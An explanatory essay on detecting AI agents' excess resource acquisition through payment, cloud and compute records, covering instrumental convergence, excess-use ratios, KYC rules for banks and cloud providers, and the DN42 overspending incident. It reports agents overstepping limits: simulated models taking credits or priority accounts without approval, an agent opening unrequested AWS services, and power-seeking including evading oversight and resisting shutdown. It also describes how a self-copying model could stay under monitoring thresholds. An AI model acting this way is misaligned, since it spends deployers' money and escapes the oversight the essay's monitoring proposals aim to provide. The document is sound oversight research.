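# Payment, cloud and compute records as evidence of resource acquisition by AI agents

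## Why an AI agent's purchases and accounts might reveal its aims

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps, such as buying things, signing up for services or running code, with little human direction. Many of these actions leave a record with an outside firm. A card company logs a charge, a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computers over the internet) logs when a machine starts, and a company that sells access to AI models counts the calls it bills for. These firms keep records for their own commercial and legal reasons, even if the person running the agent is careless or dishonest. Some AI governance researchers therefore ask whether the records could show that an agent is gathering more money, accounts or computing power than its work requires. Gaining such resources is called resource acquisition.

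An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that sets it to work and is responsible for its accounts. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for the company that operates an AI system and offers it to users. The wider sense suits financial records better, because a bank deals with whoever holds the account. A deployer often gives the agent a bounded goal, which limited effort and resources can satisfy, after which the agent stops. For example, "Book a flight to Copenhagen for under $400" is bounded, while "Grow this portfolio" is open-ended because no balance would complete the task.

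The most direct way to learn what an agent is pursuing would be to read its instructions, but few outsiders can. Chan and colleagues write that the company running an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to keep them, while a firm whose service the agent uses sees only what concerns that service. Some cloud providers promise business customers that they will keep no logs of what passes through a language model. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), people outside the leading AI companies also have little information about how those companies design and test their systems.

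Reading an agent's instructions might not reveal its aims. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), traces an agent's objectives to its training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the agent's stored memories, a mixture that no human fully controls or observes. An agent's purchases can at least be counted, and outside parties such as payment processors and cloud providers have already recorded them.

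### Why more resources serve most goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The rules of chess don't involve money or hardware, but more time, energy and matter would help the robot play. A powerful enough system that cared only about chess would therefore have a reason to take these resources and no particular reason to avoid taking them from others.

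Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom offered the thesis as a way to predict some of an agent's nearer objectives without knowing its final goal. A bank looking at a stranger's account is in roughly the same position, since it doesn't know the holder's final goal either. Bostrom also cautioned that the thesis does not make particular actions predictable. An agent may find ways of getting resources that nobody has thought to monitor.

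The part of the argument that is strictly provable is small. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets it out. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies (complete rules for acting) open to an agent with its present means, and $\Pi_2$ the set open to it with greater means. If $\Pi_2$ contains everything in $\Pi_1$, at the same value and no added cost, then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

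where $V$ is the expected value of a policy by the agent's own objective and "sup" marks the best value it can attain or approach. Extra options never lower that best value, because all the old policies are still on the menu. But the two sides may be equal. An agent with one cheap flight to book gains nothing from a second credit card. Nor does real acquisition usually come free of added cost: it takes time, uses up money and may provoke a response.

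An agent with a bounded goal may still be under pressure to acquire resources. In Bostrom's example, an agent is told to make 32 paperclips. Once the paperclips exist, it could spend further resources checking repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Suppose it is 99% sure of success after the first count, and each further round of testing and repair removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The rounds then add 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 percentage points to the probability of success, and so on. If testing costs the agent nothing, every round is worth running and it never stops. If each round costs the equivalent of 0.05 points, it stops after two. How much the agent spends therefore depends heavily on whether its objective takes account of cost. An agent with its deployer's card, an instruction to succeed and no mention of price is close to the case of free testing,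 so the definition of a bounded goal has to include when to stop.

Philosophers have challenged the thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines: that some things would help with many different goals, and that many agents would pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis with decision theory and randomly chosen desires. Gallow finds some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance, but these do not amount to a general desire for money.

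Thorstad mainly disputes a much stronger claim, that AI agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Even if that claim is false, purchases can be informative as long as agents pursuing something beyond their task acquire excess resources noticeably more often than agents keeping to it. So far, the evidence on whether they do comes mostly from simulations.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven simulated workplace tasks, each with an approved route and a shortcut that policy usually forbade. Two of the tasks directly concern resources. In one, a cloud service was about to run short of credits, and the agent could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In the other, the agent had a deadline for a job on graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing) and could submit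 the job under a higher-priority account that nobody had assigned to the agent.

Across all seven tasks, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). When the researchers blocked the approved route, the count rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Agents took a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when the researchers made it useless. In the credits task with the approved route blocked, the model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

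So usefulness does seem to drive some of the taking, but in 83 of the 86 cases, an audit of the transcripts found that the shortcut served the task the researchers had set. An accountant looking at those 500 credits would have found a real excess that served only the assigned job. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly cautions that, in tests that score what a model writes, output that looks like resource-seeking does not establish that the model holds a matching goal. The models in *Instrumental Choices* have also had stronger successors since, so the 5.1% describes only the models tested at the time.

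*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) comes closer to what an outside firm would have to do. It defines the minimum resources and permissions that a task needs and looks for agents that exceed them. Over 2,800 system-administration tasks with seven leading models, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5% per model. Power-seeking here includes evading oversight and resisting shutdown as well as acquiring resources. AI judges scored the agents using the full list of commands and the agent's stated reasoning. Even so, the judges tended to flag too much, and the researchers had to revise their prompts and correct the results against human labels. A payment company would have to make the same judgement without the commands or the reasoning.

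### Computing power as a hard constraint

The argument is stronger for computing power, or compute, than for other resources. Arbel and colleagues build on the convergence thesis to argue that agents face a "hard resource constraint". Any agent with a goal needs resources, and they count permissions among these because a missing licence or access right can stop a project as surely as a lack of cash. An agent cannot run without compute, and with more of it the agent can run more copies of itself, reason through more steps and use more memory. People similarly need food to do anything, but there is a limit to how much more thinking they can do by eating more.

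Arbel and colleagues want to use AI agents' need for resources as leverage. They propose a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents, whose property the law could confiscate when the agents cause harm. Someone reading records can use the same need to work out where to look. Unless the deployer owns the hardware, an agent gets its compute from a firm that meters and bills for it. Deployers can run downloadable agents on their own machines, and some will, but Chan and colleagues note that renting is the default for businesses.

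An agent sorting invoices and an agent copying itself across the internet both need at least some compute, so an observer can't distinguish them by that need alone. The observer has to compare how much compute an agent acquires with how much its assigned task requires.

### The firms behind one purchase

Payment companies, cloud providers and compute vendors could attempt that comparison. A compute vendor sells computing power, either as rented machines or as paid calls to an AI model it hosts. A large cloud provider may well be a compute vendor too. Following a single purchase shows how these firms' positions differ.

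Suppose a small company deploys an agent to turn 9,000 scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The agent decides to rent a server, opens an account with a cloud provider and enters the company's card number. The provider's payment processor requests approval for a $40 charge, and the request travels over a card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank can see the amount, the time, the seller's name and line of business, and the account to be charged, but not what kind of machine the $40 pays for. The card network carries messages between many banks and sellers, so it handles a wide range of transactions, but each message contains little detail.

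The cloud provider has details that the bank lacks. Its logs show when the account opened, what size of machine the agent chose, when it started and how long it ran. They would also show a second and third machine on the same account, which the bank might not learn of until the next bill. The provider knows which card pays for the account but not what that card buys elsewhere.

The program on the server sends the invoices, page by page, to a hosted AI model that reads them. The firm selling access to that model logs an access key, the number of calls, the volume of data and perhaps the content, depending on its privacy commitments to customers. If 9,000 calls arrive and then stop, that is consistent with the job. If the calls continue for a week after the last invoice, something has changed, but only someone who knows there were 9,000 invoices would notice.

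The deployer has that number. The bank sees a modest charge from a well-known seller, the cloud provider sees a new customer renting a small machine, and the model vendor sees a heavily used API key. None of this looks odd. If the agent then opened a second account with another provider, using another card, that provider would also see only a new customer.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) deals with a related problem, fraud against agents that spend money. It distinguishes five levels of observation and records which of its twenty types of attack each level can detect. In one example, a seller with the correct web domain and payment address delivers a real service but charges 30% above the listed price. Every identity check passes because the seller's identity is genuine. An agent that buys too much through a properly registered account would pass for the same reason.

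*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, who rated doing far more than a task requires among the most usable signs that an AI system has escaped human control. The study adds billing anomalies and patterns of compute buying as a complementary source of evidence. But the cloud providers and model vendors that can see these traces are not the organisations now watching for AI safety risks. The study's framework was also exploratory, and when it appeared in June 2026, nobody had validated it against a real incident.

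### What financial firms already look for

Banks use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what an account is for, though for reasons other than uncovering an AI agent's aims. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes American rules that require financial institutions to identify their customers and to use that knowledge to halt transactions with dangerous ones.

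Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require financial firms to look for and obstruct attempts to pass off criminal proceeds as legitimate income. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are part of how firms comply.

Transaction monitoring is the automated search of account activity for patterns that a person should review. For example, software might flag an account that suddenly receives ten times its usual income, and an analyst then checks whether there is an innocent reason.

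In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton argues that these arrangements could extend to agents. Financial activity is numerical, and much of it passes through a few large firms that can both observe and block transactions. Chan and colleagues had earlier suggested flagging agents that make large transactions, use substantial compute or run many sub-agents (agents started by another agent), and pausing them until it is clear that the user approves, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. Cryptocurrency weakens the scheme because payments don't have to go through a bank. Denton answers that agents must still exchange it for ordinary money somewhere, and that those exchange points can be monitored, though Marino and Juels list several ways around them.

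Money-laundering controls are an imperfect precedent because they are designed to detect money with a criminal source or destination. An agent that rents too many servers may be spending legally obtained money on a lawful product from a reputable seller. In that case, the only problem is how much it bought, or that it bought anything at all. Denton mentions a journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. The card statement would show a grocery order, and only someone who knew what the journalist had authorised could tell that the agent had exceeded its authority.

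Any test for excess resource use needs a stated task to measure against. Expected use is the spending, accounts and computing power that the task should need, with a margin for error. Excess use is whatever an agent obtains or keeps beyond that. The narrow question for payment companies, cloud providers and compute vendors is whether they can notice spending, account creation or capacity growth that exceeds what the stated task should need.

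## Working out what a stated task should need

Judging whether a purchase is excessive requires an estimate of what the task needs. The company with 9,000 invoices could get one from a trial run. Suppose the agent processes 100 invoices in six minutes on one rented machine, with calls to the hosted model costing 80 cents. The full job should then take nine hours and cost $112, made up of $72 for calls and the $40 that the cloud provider charges in advance for the server. Bad scans and repeated calls could raise the time and cost, so the company adds 50% to each. Expected use is then $168 and 13.5 machine-hours (a machine-hour is one machine running for one hour), with one account at the cloud provider and one at the model vendor.

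If a trial isn't practical, the estimate can come from records of similar jobs or from a count of the work, such as the number of pages to read or network addresses to check.

### Money, accounts and capacity

The invoice estimate covers spending, accounts and capacity, which an observer should measure separately. Spending is how much money goes out over a given period. The observer should sort accounts by kind as well as count them, because a second login with the same cloud provider may be a convenience, while an invoice job has no need for an account at a cryptocurrency exchange. Capacity is the computing power available to the agent, whether or not the agent uses it. It includes machines, storage and any permitted rate of calls to a model.

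Any of these can be excessive while the others look normal. Suppose the agent finishes the invoices on schedule but leaves its machine running for ten more days. The card statement still shows $112, well within the $168, because the idle machine is paid for from the prepaid $40. The cloud provider's logs show 249 machine-hours, about 18 times the expected 13.5.

Agents can also open new accounts without the user noticing. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it, but also signed him up for services he had never requested from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Repairing one machine would not normally require new cloud services, so even free ones would count as excess use.

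### The excess ratio

For each measure, the excess ratio compares observed use $O$ with expected use $E$ over the same period:

$$R = \frac{O}{E}, \qquad E = (1+m)\,\hat{e},$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the best estimate of what the task needs and $m$ is the margin for error. In the invoice job $m$ is 0.5. Any $R$ above 1 is excess use. The ratio breaks down when the task should need nothing at all, as with new accounts in Posta's case or machines after the last invoice, because $E$ is then zero. The observer has to report the plain surplus instead: one unrequested account, or 240 machine-hours.

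The margin should reflect how badly people estimate such work. CFO Dive reports on a survey by Mavvrik, which sells software for managing AI costs, in which only 11% of organisations could forecast their AI spending to within 10%, down from 15% in 2025. According to CIO Dive, the survey covered 396 enterprises in April and May 2026. These figures concern company budgets rather than single tasks, and Mavvrik benefits if the problem looks large, but a 10% margin would probably flag many deployers that had only forecast poorly. The spread of costs in similar past jobs is a better guide. If those jobs cost between half and three times the estimate, $m$ should be about 2.

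A wide margin also lets an agent take a little too much on every task. An observer can set a much tighter percentage margin for a deployer's total than for any single task, because random errors partly cancel when tasks are added together. If the cost of one task typically differs from its estimate by 50%, the total for 100 similar and independent tasks typically differs by only 5%, since the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. This doesn't work if one cause, such as a price rise, pushes the costs of all the tasks in the same direction.

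The choice of time window matters just as much. A task that should cost $300 over 30 days has an estimate of $10 a day, leaving aside the margin. An agent that spends $200 on setup on the first day has spent 20 times that day's estimate, but may still finish the month under budget. An agent that spends $20 every day shows no burst, but its total reaches $600, twice the estimate. The observer therefore needs a short window to catch bursts and a long one to catch accumulation. The long window must extend past the end of the task to catch what the agent keeps. Short windows also need prompt data, and cloud bills can lag use by about a day.

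### The precedent in banking

American banks already make a looser version of this comparison. *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), a rule from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), requires a firm to identify its customer, identify the people behind a customer that is a company, understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, and monitor the account for suspicious transactions.

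*Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* links the monitoring of a customer's transactions to the purpose of the account. It is guidance for bank examiners from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US regulators agree common standards. Under the guidance, when an account opens, the bank should work out which transactions the customer would normally make and use them as the baseline for spotting suspicious ones. For a low-risk customer, the type of account may be enough to establish this. For a riskier one, the bank may ask about total sales, major suppliers and the expected volume of domestic and foreign transactions. If activity changes significantly without explanation, the bank has reason to look at the customer again.

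None of this requires a bank to write down a figure and divide by it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) mentions "expected account activity" only as one kind of extra information that a firm might collect about a higher-risk company. The purpose in question is also much broader than a task. A bank may know that an account belongs to a small software business, but almost any cloud purchase fits that description, so an invoice job that should take nine hours needs its own baseline.

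The rule also doesn't cover cloud providers and model vendors, the firms that see capacity. It applies only to banks, credit unions, mutual funds and certain brokers. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, describes a proposal to extend due diligence to cloud providers, which would tell the US government if a developer appeared to be using far more compute than its claimed project required. This comparison is very close to the excess ratio, but BlueDot Impact notes that no such scheme exists. The proposal was also meant for companies training large AI models, which would use far more compute than most agents.

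A bank's customer supplies much of the information, and the bank assesses it. With an agent, it is less obvious who should estimate what a task needs. The deployer knows the task but may know little about costs. In KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), only 26% of organisations reported full, real-time visibility into what their AI systems cost to run. A cloud provider knows what thousands of customers use but not what this particular customer is trying to do. The agent may have the most detailed plan, but if it is pursuing more than its task, it can include the extra resources in its estimate. If it has misjudged the task, its estimate will contain the same mistake.

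It seems safest for the deployer to write the estimate before work starts and for someone else to compare it with similar jobs. The agent could ask for a higher figure later but not grant itself one. Similarly, the FFIEC expects banks' procedures to name who may change a customer's risk profile.

### The DN42 incident

Most of the numbers needed to calculate the ratio come from a May 2026 incident on DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet's backbone. According to *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request on the network's registry site on 9 May. The poster said it was an AI agent whose user wanted it to join DN42 and "create an index of the network". It had until the following week, when its AWS access key would expire. DN42's volunteers told the agent to read the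 registration guide.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an agent whose deployer had given it full access to an AWS account. The agent decided that the job required five machines with 48 processors each, plus load balancers (which spread traffic across machines) and small programs that AWS runs on demand. It planned to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second "with redundancy and fail-over capacity". About a day later, the deployer noticed charges of $6,531.30 on a payment card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

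The DN42 community estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month could have done the work. Lan Tian explains that members who scan the network usually announce the scan first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate of requests. A scan that follows these customs therefore has little use for enormous bandwidth.

A $5-a-month server costs about 17 cents a day. The ratios below add no margin to the community's estimate.

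| Bill | Compared with one day of the $5 server | Compared with a full month of it |
|---|---|---|
| $6,531.30 (original) | about 39,000 | about 1,300 |
| $1,894 (after the reduction) | about 11,000 | about 380 |

The full month is arguably the fairer comparison, because the deployer might have had to pay for the month anyway. The original bill is the better guide to what the agent obtained, because AWS's reduction changed what the deployer owed, not how much computing had run. The choice hardly affects the conclusion here, because even if the community's estimate were ten times too low, the smallest figure in the table would still be 38.

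Network capacity can also be checked against what the task needed. The deployer later promised to restart with a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The five machines had up to 22.5 gigabits per second each, or 112.5 together, which is 1,125 times that limit and more than five times the agent's own target of 20. On paper, one machine could have carried the whole scan, with a second as a spare. But if the estimate had come from the agent's plan, the five machines would have matched expected use exactly.

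The machines in the plan do not account for the whole bill. Spread over five machines and 24 hours, $6,531.30 comes to about $54 per machine-hour, far more than a general-purpose machine of that size normally costs. The deployer said the agent had repeatedly applied the same template, a file listing the machines and services that AWS should create. Each new application duplicated the set, so at least part of the excess looks like a repeated error rather than a plan to gather computing power. DN42 members may also have added to the cost. Lan Tian's write-up has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is outbound data, for which AWS charges), which suggests that members were trying to run up the bill.

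All of this comes from Lan Tian's write-up and the deployer's own statements. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, points out that outsiders can't readily check the original posts, which either require a login or are missing from the public archive. The write-up also gives the bill as both $6,531.30 and $6,531.10, a trivial discrepancy that suggests nobody has published the invoice. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one reader could not tell whether the episode was real or "an extraordinary piece of performance art". It is a sound worked example whether or not it happened, but only one anecdote about how agents behave.

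### Where the estimate fails

DN42 was an easy case because the overshoot was so large, but the instruction was vague. On the network's chat channel, members wondered whether the agent was looking for routing data, which others had perhaps already collected, or a list of the actual machines. Fetching existing data would need almost no computing power, and scanning the addresses in use would need a small server. An agent that took "index" to mean checking every possible address would never finish. Lan Tian's write-up includes a scanning calculation for the address block fd00::/8, which contains $2^{120}$ addresses. At a trillion addresses a second, a full sweep would take about 40 quadrillion years. Depending on how the instruction is read, the expected use could therefore be almost nothing or have no practical limit. Before an observer can compute a ratio, the deployer has to say which addresses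 count and when the index is complete.

Some tasks are meant to produce growth. If an agent is told to grow a portfolio, a doubled balance is success, so the ratio of observed to expected money would tell an observer little. The other measures may still work, because a trading agent should need only one brokerage account and a modest amount of compute, and a new cloud account would stand out. Tasks that involve growing a business are harder to assess, because more customers can justify more servers, advertising and accounts. The observer can instead check the cost per customer, and investigate if capacity keeps rising while the number of customers doesn't.

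Deployers can also pad their estimates, often to keep a job from halting halfway. If a task needs $100 and the deployer declares $1,000, an agent can spend $900 and the ratio of spending to estimate will be only 0.9. Padding is visible when job after job finishes at a tenth of its estimate. It is much harder to see when the agent spends the excess, because the estimate then looks accurate. Only a comparison with other deployers' similar jobs would expose it.

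The most common problem is ordinary overspending. In a survey behind McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, 93% of respondents reported exceeding their AI budgets. If single tasks overran that often, an overrun alone would be almost worthless as evidence. Even if every agent with aims beyond its task overspent, an overrun would be only about 1.08 times as likely from such an agent as from an ordinary one (1 divided by 0.93). Any useful evidence would have to come from the size of the overrun. Reported waste is a rough guide to what is normal. *Why cloud bills can grow faster than companies expect* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that cloud users surveyed by the software company Flexera estimated, without an audit, that they wasted 29% of their spending. A company that wastes 29% of its budget is buying about 1.4 times what it needs, with or without an agent.

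Large overruns can be innocent too, especially when nobody is monitoring the spending. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on an AI coding project and took nearly five months to notice. Even if they noticed an overrun, 21% of companies would have no way to stop it in real time, according to Plumb (2026) in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*.

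Neglect also inflates the other two measures. *Enterprises trust their AI agents are scoped correctly*, from Compare the Cloud, reports that large organisations had paused or dropped 31% of their agent pilots, many of which still had live credentials. An account that outlives its task is often one that nobody closed. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, found that 82% of enterprises had agents they had been unaware of, so any expected number of accounts is doubtful.

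The observed figure can also be wrong. Shanklin (2026) reports in *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* that a fault at AWS in July 2026 made some customers' estimated bills jump from a few cents to billions of dollars. Amazon said the estimates did not reflect actual usage. An observer relying on them would have computed ratios far above DN42's for customers who had bought nothing unusual.

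Even when a very large ratio is accurate, it does not show what caused it. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was then charged $14,000 in a single day, after thieves stole its access keys and used them to run AI models. The charge was 28,000 to 42,000 times the agency's usual daily bill, a range that includes the DN42 case's ratio of 39,000. The agency had also been experimenting with a chatbot that it expected to cost less than $100, and the charge was about 140 times that estimate. An observer could not determine from either ratio that the buyer was a thief, or whether an agent was involved.

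## Identifying who is behind an account

A large excess ratio is easier to interpret if the account holder is known, because the holder can explain the purchase or confirm that nobody ordered it. Banks have been identifying their customers for decades. Their know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the model for several proposals to identify people who rent computing power, and for the checks on AI agents that payment companies began to pilot in 2026.

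### The steps of a bank's KYC check

Suppose the company with the 9,000 invoices opens a business bank account before setting its agent to work. To identify the company, the bank first collects its legal name, registered address, proof of incorporation and tax number, along with the names, birth dates and addresses of the people who run it. The bank then verifies these details against evidence that the applicant doesn't control, such as a government register of companies.

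Because a company can hide its owners, the bank also looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites a FinCEN definition that covers any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. If two founders hold 60% and 30% of the invoice company and an investor holds the other 10%, both founders are beneficial owners, but the investor is one only if they exercise substantial control. An AI agent could not be listed on the form even if it made most of the company's decisions. The companies that Arbel and colleagues propose, owned by people and run by agents, would pass this step because they have human owners.

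The bank then checks all of these names against sanctions lists of people and organisations that American firms may not deal with, and checks them again as the lists change. It also asks what the account is for, which helps it set the baseline of normal transactions that the FFIEC's guidance calls for.

Owners sell their shares and businesses change what they do, so the bank reviews its information from time to time, more often for customers it considers risky. It reports any suspicious activity it finds to the government.

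Identifying customers is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. A bank can spread the cost of checking a customer over years of business, whereas a cloud provider may rent out a server for nine hours and charge $40. Banks were also slow to take on this work. Regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law in this area, from 1972 to 1985, and compliance stayed low until they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

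### A proposal for the largest buyers of computing power

In 2023, American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI hardware. Egan and Heim proposed such a duty because Chinese organisations could rent chips that US export controls stopped them from buying, and because the government had little warning of who was training the most capable, and possibly dangerous, AI models. The scheme would mainly cover cloud companies, though they suggested it could extend to technology firms training models on their own hardware.

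The checks would apply only above a threshold, set by the total number of arithmetic operations that a customer's rented chips perform. A cloud provider can estimate this from its billing data:

$$F = \sum_j 3600\,h_j\,s_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the number of chip-hours the customer has rented on chips of type $j$ (two chips for three hours make six chip-hours), and $s_j$ is the number of operations that such a chip can perform per second. Chips rarely run at full speed, so $F$ is an upper limit. The provider doesn't need to see the customer's data or programs to calculate it.

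Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of the time, with warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of it. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so the first warning would come at roughly $25 million. The DN42 agent's original bill of $6,531.30 is about 1/3,800 of that. Computing has become cheaper since 2023, so the warning would now come at a lower sum, but still far above the agent's bill.

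A customer over the threshold would go through much the same steps as at a bank, including saying in general terms what the computing was for. Providers would cut off anyone who did not complete these steps. They would keep records on all customers over the threshold but report to the government only those who fitted a "high-risk" profile. Possible grounds for a report include a name on a sanctions or export-control list, strong links to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more computing than the leading models typically need.

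Providers would also watch for purchases beyond the expected scope of the stated project, much as in the proposal BlueDot Impact describes. Egan and Heim concede that providers would struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose, because cloud companies promise their customers privacy and some have designed services they cannot inspect at all. They suggest relying on information providers already have, such as the type of chips, how they are connected and how long they run.

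An agent that rents small amounts of computing would escape these checks, and Egan and Heim did not intend to catch it. They argue that a threshold low enough to cover every AI project would produce too much information to be useful. They expected customers to be either far below the threshold or at or above it, with few just below. They also left out the computing used to run finished models, which is probably most of what an agent would rent.

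In a footnote, Egan and Heim raise the possibility of an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They want measures to ensure that whoever obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity. But such a model could rent one machine at a time from many providers and stay far below the threshold at each. It would be more likely to face checks under the tiered arrangement they mention elsewhere, in which every cloud customer undergoes a light identity check and only the largest undergo full due diligence.

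### American rules on cloud customers

The lighter checks have had a possible legal basis since 2021, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to combat malicious hacking. The order requires the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations that would make American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented machines, storage and networks) verify the identity of foreign persons who open or hold accounts (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). Egan and Heim note that the order applies to all such services, so it would cover a $40 server as well as a supercomputer. The order places a duty on the Secretary, and cloud providers don't have to do anything until the department issues a final rule.

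The US Commerce Department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. Each provider would have to run a "customer identification program", which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compares with the know-your-customer (KYC) requirements in other industries. According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, American providers would also have to ensure that foreign resellers of their services complied.

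A covered service is broadly defined as one that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which customers can run software they choose. The $5 server that the DN42 community recommended would qualify. Paid calls to a hosted AI model probably would not, because the customer sends data to someone else's software and doesn't install any. In the invoice job, the provider of the $40 server would therefore have to check a foreign customer, but the vendor selling $72 of model calls probably would not.

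The proposed rule depends more on a customer's nationality than on how much it rents. An American cloud provider would have to verify the invoice company's identity if the company were in Lisbon, however little its agent rented, but if it were in Ohio, the provider would only have to satisfy itself that the company was not foreign. Even that probably means asking every applicant for some information, so the rule could affect domestic agents somewhat too. It does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not yet enacted, in a summary based on a copy of the document from March 2025.

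A different American rule did take effect on 19 November 2026. In 2009, BIS had concluded that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. A data centre in a third country could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

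Anyone exporting or passing on advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres already serving such customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

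Computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chips' computing power in US export rules. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's note on an earlier rule, equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. At that rate, the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{790{,}000{,}000} \times 50{,}000 \approx 760 \text{ chips}.$$

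An agent renting one chip is far below this limit. The limit could still matter if it applies to small customers' combined use, and the law firms' summaries leave some doubt about that. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on access at one data centre or a group of linked ones, while Wiley's alert refers to the computing power that a data centre provides to "an entity". If the limit covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, the operator has a reason to ask even the smallest customer where its parent company is, but no reason to ask what the customer's agent is doing.

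Another American rule, from January 2026, makes KYC part of an export application. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters of Nvidia's H200 chips must describe the recipient's KYC procedures to BIS and list intended remote users in certain countries. The procedures have to keep out military, military-intelligence and weapons-related users. They would not screen out an agent that rented ten times the compute its task needed if its deployer had no such connection.

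### Know-your-agent checks

Payment companies have a more immediate reason to identify agents: their fraud systems keep mistaking them for criminals. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, quotes Lev Brodsky of the payment firm FinteqHub on the problem. A purchase from a cloud server at 3 a.m., with none of the usual signs of a person using the website, looks suspicious but is routine for an agent carrying out a task.

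Know-your-agent (KYA) checks tie a paying agent to an operator and to stated limits of authority. A bank has to ask who the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it, according to Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*). Gordon also reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa agreed in September 2026 to work on a common framework, which card networks, digital wallets and online marketplaces would use to recognise trusted agents from one another's systems. Visa and Mastercard have also released products for managing the risks agents pose (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*).

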